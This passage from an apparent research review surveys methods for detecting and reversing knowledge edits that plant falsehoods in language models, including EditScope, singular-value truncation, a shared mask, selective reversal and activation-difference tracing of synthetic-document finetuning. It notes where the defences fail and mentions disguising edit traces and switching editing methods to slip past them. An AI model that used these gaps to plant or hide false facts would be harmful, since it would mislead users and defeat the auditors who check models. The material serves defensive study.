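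The classifiers also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the two models. Someone checking a fine-tuned model for unknown edits could make practice edits in a public base model, train a classifier on them, and use it on the fine-tuned model. Changing the kind of facts sometimes hurt performance more. A classifier trained on zsRE edits and tested on CounterFact edits still scored about 90% for ROME, but for MALMEN it scored 25.9% on GPT-J and 6.8% on GPT2-XL. The 6.8% score probably means that the classifier missed almost every edit.

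The study trained and tested each classifier on the same editing method, so that failure doesn't show how well the classifiers detect edits from unfamiliar methods. The study lists unknown methods as a limitation, and it leaves open how well a classifier trained on ROME edits would detect a MALMEN edit.

Even the best-scoring classifier would be hard to use on a large scale. The ROME classifier for GPT-J and zsRE had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4% on a test with about as many edited facts as unedited ones, which implies that it falsely flagged about 1.4% of the unedited facts. If only one of 10,000 facts were edited, the classifier would probably find it but would also raise about 140 false alarms. It would also flag corrections as readily as falsehoods, because it detects edits rather than errors.

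*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the task to sorting edits into types, such as misinformation and bias. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that both approaches need a list of suspected facts, which they call highly impractical. A checker who asked only about the moon landing would miss an edit about Gazi University. They therefore tried to work from the model's weights alone.

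### Telling whether anyone edited the weights

Youssef and colleagues based one of their tests on the singular value decomposition, which Zhang and colleagues also used in their work on collapse. They expected a ROME edit to be mainly in the largest parts of the decomposition, because it has to override what the model already stores. They removed the largest part, then the two largest, and so on up to the fifteen largest. Each version of the model then continued the same 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens.

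Edited models changed their continuations of a passage more often than unedited ones. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage before an edit and 2.46 after. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The passages were unrelated to the edited facts, so a checker doesn't need to suspect a particular fact.

Another clue is specific to ROME, which adds a multiple of the same row to every row of the matrix it edits. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of those multiples had the same sign, so most rows moved in the same direction and became far more alike. In GPT2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold for one group of edits. In Llama 3, about half the multiples were positive and half negative, and the similarity hardly changed. A checker relying on this clue would therefore catch edits in the older GPT models but miss them in Llama 3.

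These results are differences between averages and don't include a false-alarm rate for a single model. The comparison was also between edited and original weights, but most models people share have had some fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning might produce some of the same signs.

### Recovering the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues built a tool called EditScope to identify what an edit planted. EditScope treats the edited weight matrix as the input and keeps the text fixed, the reverse of how a language model normally works. The text is five new tokens with random content, which only give the model something to process. The researchers insert one edited matrix after another and train other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the object that each edit planted.

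The training set contained 600 edits from 20 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. The test set contained 300 other edits from those relations and 330 from 11 relations absent from the training set.

| Editing method and model | Planted object recovered, familiar relations | Planted object recovered, new relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
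| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, gave nearly the same results as ROME. EditScope's success seems to depend on the edit being excessive, planting the object so strongly that the model can produce it without being given the question. AlphaEdit avoids that excess, and EditScope almost never works on its edits.

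EditScope needs more than the edited weights. It needs to know which layer to examine, and it needs hundreds of practice edits made with a known method in the same base model. A checker who can make those edits usually has a clean copy of the model and could compare the weights directly. The tool would be more useful for a model fine-tuned after editing, but these tests did not include that case.

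The object alone does not identify the falsehood either. If EditScope returns "Rome", the edit might concern the Eiffel Tower, a football club or somebody's birthplace. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess the relation. On Llama 3, its accuracy was 92.4% when choosing between two relations but 26.6% when choosing among 30, compared with 3.6% for a random baseline. Even with the correct relation, an auditor would still not know the subject. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes disguising the traces of edits that protect private information, but this would also hinder auditors looking for false edits.

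### Why removal is easier than recovery

An edit can be removed without anyone knowing what it says. Youssef and colleagues delete the largest parts of the edited matrix and keep the rest. In symbols, if W′ is the edited matrix and its parts are σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, they replace it with

σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + σₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂vₖ₊₂ᵀ + …

where k is the number of parts they drop. This takes no training and no information about the planted fact.

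A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the original matrix is diagonal, with 0.5, 1 and 0.8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0, 0), so the matrix returns (0.5, 0, 0), which stands for "Paris". A false edit adds 5 to the first entry:

diag(0.5, 1, 0.8) → diag(5.5, 1, 0.8)

For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the sizes of the parts are just those entries. The largest part is now 5.5, and dropping it leaves

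diag(0, 1, 0.8)

The planted 5 is gone, but so is the original 0.5, because both were in the same part. The tower's key now returns nothing. Someone who sees only the 5.5 can't tell that it was 5 plus 0.5, since 4.7 plus 0.8 gives the same total.

The size of the edit matters too. If the edit had raised the first entry only from 0.5 to 0.9, the largest part would be the unrelated 1. Dropping it would damage a fact the edit hadn't touched and leave the falsehood in place. Dropping the largest part of a matrix that nobody had edited would also damage a fact that should be kept.

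A real model has more to fall back on than this matrix does, because other parts and other layers also help it recall a fact. The old answer therefore often returns. Youssef and colleagues tested 310 ROME edits from CounterFact on each of four models, with these results:

| Model | Old answer after dropping one part | Best result for the old answer | Planted answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
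| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 parts dropped) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 parts) | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 parts) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 parts) | 26.1% |

GPT-J almost stopped giving the planted answer, but in nearly a fifth of cases it gave neither that answer nor its original one. Qwen2.5 still gave the planted answer about a quarter of the time. For example, one edit had credited the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, and Qwen2.5 still gave Nissan as the maker.

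The researchers could choose the best number of parts to drop because they knew the original answers. This mattered little for ROME, where dropping 15 parts worked nearly as well as the best number in all four models. It mattered much more for other methods, and a checker who doesn't know which method was used has no obvious way to choose the number. Dropping one part worked best for MEND, and dropping a second in GPT-J cut the share of restored answers from 71% to 11%. For AlphaEdit, restoring 81% of answers in GPT2-XL required dropping 475 parts, and restoring 64% in Llama 3 required dropping 2,162.

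MEMIT edits were also harder to reverse than ROME edits. Reversal restored at most 55% of old answers in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral. When MEMIT wrote 1,000 facts at once, the best results fell to 47% and 67%.

The score counts only the next token, so it can be too generous or too strict. GPT2-XL's original answer about David Beckham began with "soccer player", and its answer after the reversal began with "footballer", which means the same. Llama 3 originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian. The false edit changed this to Belgian, and the reversal then changed it to American, replacing the planted falsehood with a new one.

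Accurately reversing an edit can also restore an error the model made before the edit. Llama 3 originally described the French aviator Charles Nungesser as a native of the United States. An AlphaEdit edit changed the location to Mumbai, and the reversal changed it back to the United States.

Edited Llama 3 models did about as well on six general tests after the reversal as before it. Across the tested prompts, the reversal also brought their overall next-token probabilities much closer to those of the original models. Neither measure covers neighboring facts, such as where the Louvre is.

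### The old fact under the new one

If the old answer can come back without anyone supplying it, the edit can't have erased it completely. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by looking for weights that different edits have in common. They trained a single mask to work for every edit, using a grid of ones and zeros to mark which weights in the edited matrix to keep (one) or delete (zero).

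The mask was trained to make the old answer more probable than the planted one, delete no more than about a tenth of the weights, and keep the model's output close to the original. The ROME experiment used 3,000 CounterFact edits for training and 1,700 others from the same ten relations for testing.

| Model | Old answer preferred, ROME test edits | Old answer preferred, MEMIT test edits |
|---|---|---|
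| GPT2-XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 70% |

This study uses a weaker definition of "reversal" than the previous one. An edit counts as reversed if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", even if its top prediction is something else. The model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of test cases. On ROME edits from ten relations left out of training, the old answer was more likely than the false one in 77% of cases for GPT2-XL and 59% for Llama-3.2.

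The mask contains nothing about individual subjects, and nearly every test edit concerned a subject not used to train it, so it could hardly have supplied the correct original answers for so many edits. Those answers must still have been in the model, which is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts more than they erase them.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how the suppression works in GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit made the signal from the edited layer about 35 times stronger, and later attention layers gave that signal far too much weight. The later feed-forward layers still processed the original fact much as they had before the edit. The mask removed most of the excess attention, and the model produced the original fact again.

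They suggest that this explains why edits spread so poorly to related facts. If the model still stores "Paris", it may use "Paris" when someone asks about the tower's country. That can be only part of the explanation, since the model returned to its original answer in just a fifth or so of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues classified.

The mask also repaired some unintended damage. ROME edits raised GPT2-XL's average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. One edit had broken the model completely, raising its perplexity to about 22 million, and the mask brought that down to 55. In Llama-3.2, however, the edits had done little harm, and the mask made the model slightly worse.

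When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They propose using the mask to protect a model from malicious edits, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and an attacker could try a different method. Building the mask requires the original model and thousands of edits with known answers, but neither is needed to apply it afterward.

### Removing one edit and keeping the others

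A model may contain useful corrections alongside a false edit. Dropping the largest parts of the matrix or applying the shared mask would tend to remove both the false edit and the corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo chosen edits and leave the rest.

They start from the same large parts of the edited matrix, but rather than delete them whole, they multiply each number in the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 keeps the number and a gate near 0 almost removes it. They train the gates to make the model's answers on the chosen facts match those of a stand-in for the original model, which is assumed to be unavailable. The stand-in is the edited model with all its largest parts removed. A penalty discourages changes anywhere except at the last token of the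 subject's name, where locate-and-edit methods write their facts.

They compared this with a much simpler approach that uses AlphaEdit to write the stand-in's answers back into the model. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B after 100 ROME edits, 50 of which they tried to reverse.

| Test set and approach | Chosen facts that match the original model | Other edits that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
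| CounterFact, dropping the largest parts | 79% | 31% |
| CounterFact, re-editing | 76% | 91% |
| CounterFact, selective reversal | 76% | 84% |
| zsRE, dropping the largest parts | 79% | 4% |
| zsRE, re-editing | 61% | 86% |
| zsRE, selective reversal | 73% | 87% |

Re-editing and selective reversal both kept most of the other edits, while dropping the largest parts lost most of them. Selective reversal did better than re-editing on zsRE, but on CounterFact re-editing restored as many facts and kept more of the other edits. Across most of the models and editing methods tested, re-editing kept more of the other edits on CounterFact and selective reversal kept more on zsRE, but neither consistently restored more of the chosen facts.

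On CounterFact, the edited model already matched the original on 28% of the chosen facts before any reversal, probably because some edits had not carried over to the reworded questions in this test. The scores after reversal should be compared with that baseline. Edits made with MEMIT, which spreads them over several layers, were harder to separate. On the same model and CounterFact, selective reversal kept 55% of the other MEMIT edits and re-editing kept 77%.

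Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already found the facts to reverse, and they did not test what happens when it is wrong. A false alarm could lead a developer to undo a correct update and bring back an outdated answer. Their stand-in also has a limit, because the gates learn to copy the wrong answer when dropping the largest parts fails to restore the old one.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as an eraser

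Fine-tuning can remove edits even when no one has looked for them, but its effect is too unpredictable for developers to rely on. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it removed anywhere from none to most of the edits, depending on the model, the editing method and the kind of fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested fine-tuning only some layers of Llama 2 after 100 AlphaEdit edits. Edit success was 98% after training all layers, 72% after training only the layers without edits, and 66% after training only the edited layers. An unedited model scores 20% on this measure, so even training only the edited layers left many edits in place. It also lowered the model's score on the fine-tuning task from 81.7% to 65.4%.

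Cheng and colleagues conclude that training fewer layers removes more edits. But elsewhere in the same study, training all layers of Llama 2 after 100 such edits left edit success at 48% to 66%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. The 98% in this comparison is much higher, perhaps because the training settings differed. The advantage of training only selected layers may also depend on those settings.

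When fine-tuning did remove an edit, the old answer didn't always return. One model originally answered that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Paris, and an edit changed the answer to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues observed that models often output a common word of the same kind instead.

Fine-tuning can even make a false edit take effect after it had initially failed. After an edit meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, one model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning on unrelated material it answered "English". The researchers think that other edits in the same batch had interfered with this one until fine-tuning erased them. A developer who tests a model before fine-tuning could therefore miss a falsehood that appears only afterward.

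### How hard it is to revert an edit

The evidence now suggests that ROME edits in older models are not hard to revert. Dropping a few parts of one weight matrix restored GPT2-XL's old answer more than 90% of the time, without any knowledge of the edit. EditRisk-Bench, by Mao and colleagues, argues that edits to the weights are hard to revert, and this holds up better for newer models and other methods. Dropping parts of the matrices restored about 55% to 80% of old answers in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral when the researchers knew which layers to treat and how many parts to drop.

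Developers can often stop a model from repeating a planted falsehood, but restoring its original answer is less reliable. Someone who never saw the original model also can't tell which of the restored answers are right. A developer who knows the correct fact could add it as a new edit, but like any edit, this can cause conflicts and side effects.

Once someone has noticed a false edit, it is easier to undo in principle if it left the original weights alone. *Has this Fact been Edited?* points out that when a method stores its edits in added memory, removing that memory restores the original model. For users who can't remove an in-context edit from the prompt themselves, earlier work by Youssef's group reversed such edits by prompt tuning, which trains extra input to counteract the edit.

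### Traces of synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning changes weights throughout a model, so there is no single edited matrix to examine, but it can leave other kinds of traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a way to identify the subject of a model's finetuning without seeing the training data. The method also requires access to the model from before that finetuning.

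The researchers fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to the original model and the trained model, and recorded each model's internal states in a middle layer for the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's states from the trained model's and averaged the differences. They then translated the average difference into words, and added an amplified version of it to the trained model while it generated text.

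One of the models, Gemma 3 1B, had been trained on the false claims about baking cakes. The difference translated into words such as "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science", although the web texts were not about baking. When the researchers added the difference back and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a cake-baking method.

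One study tested 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained for. When it had access to traces that the training had left in the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

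In the published cake example, the agent scored 3 out of 5. It recognized technical baking instructions but didn't mention in its summary that they were wrong. The traces can help a checker find the subject to examine, but the checker still has to compare the model's claims about that subject with a reliable source.

The traces also depend on the training documents sharing a theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though in some cases it made the training less effective. Slocum and colleagues' main training method already included ordinary web text, and their models still retained many plausible falsehoods, so a checker may find little trace of a claim planted that way.
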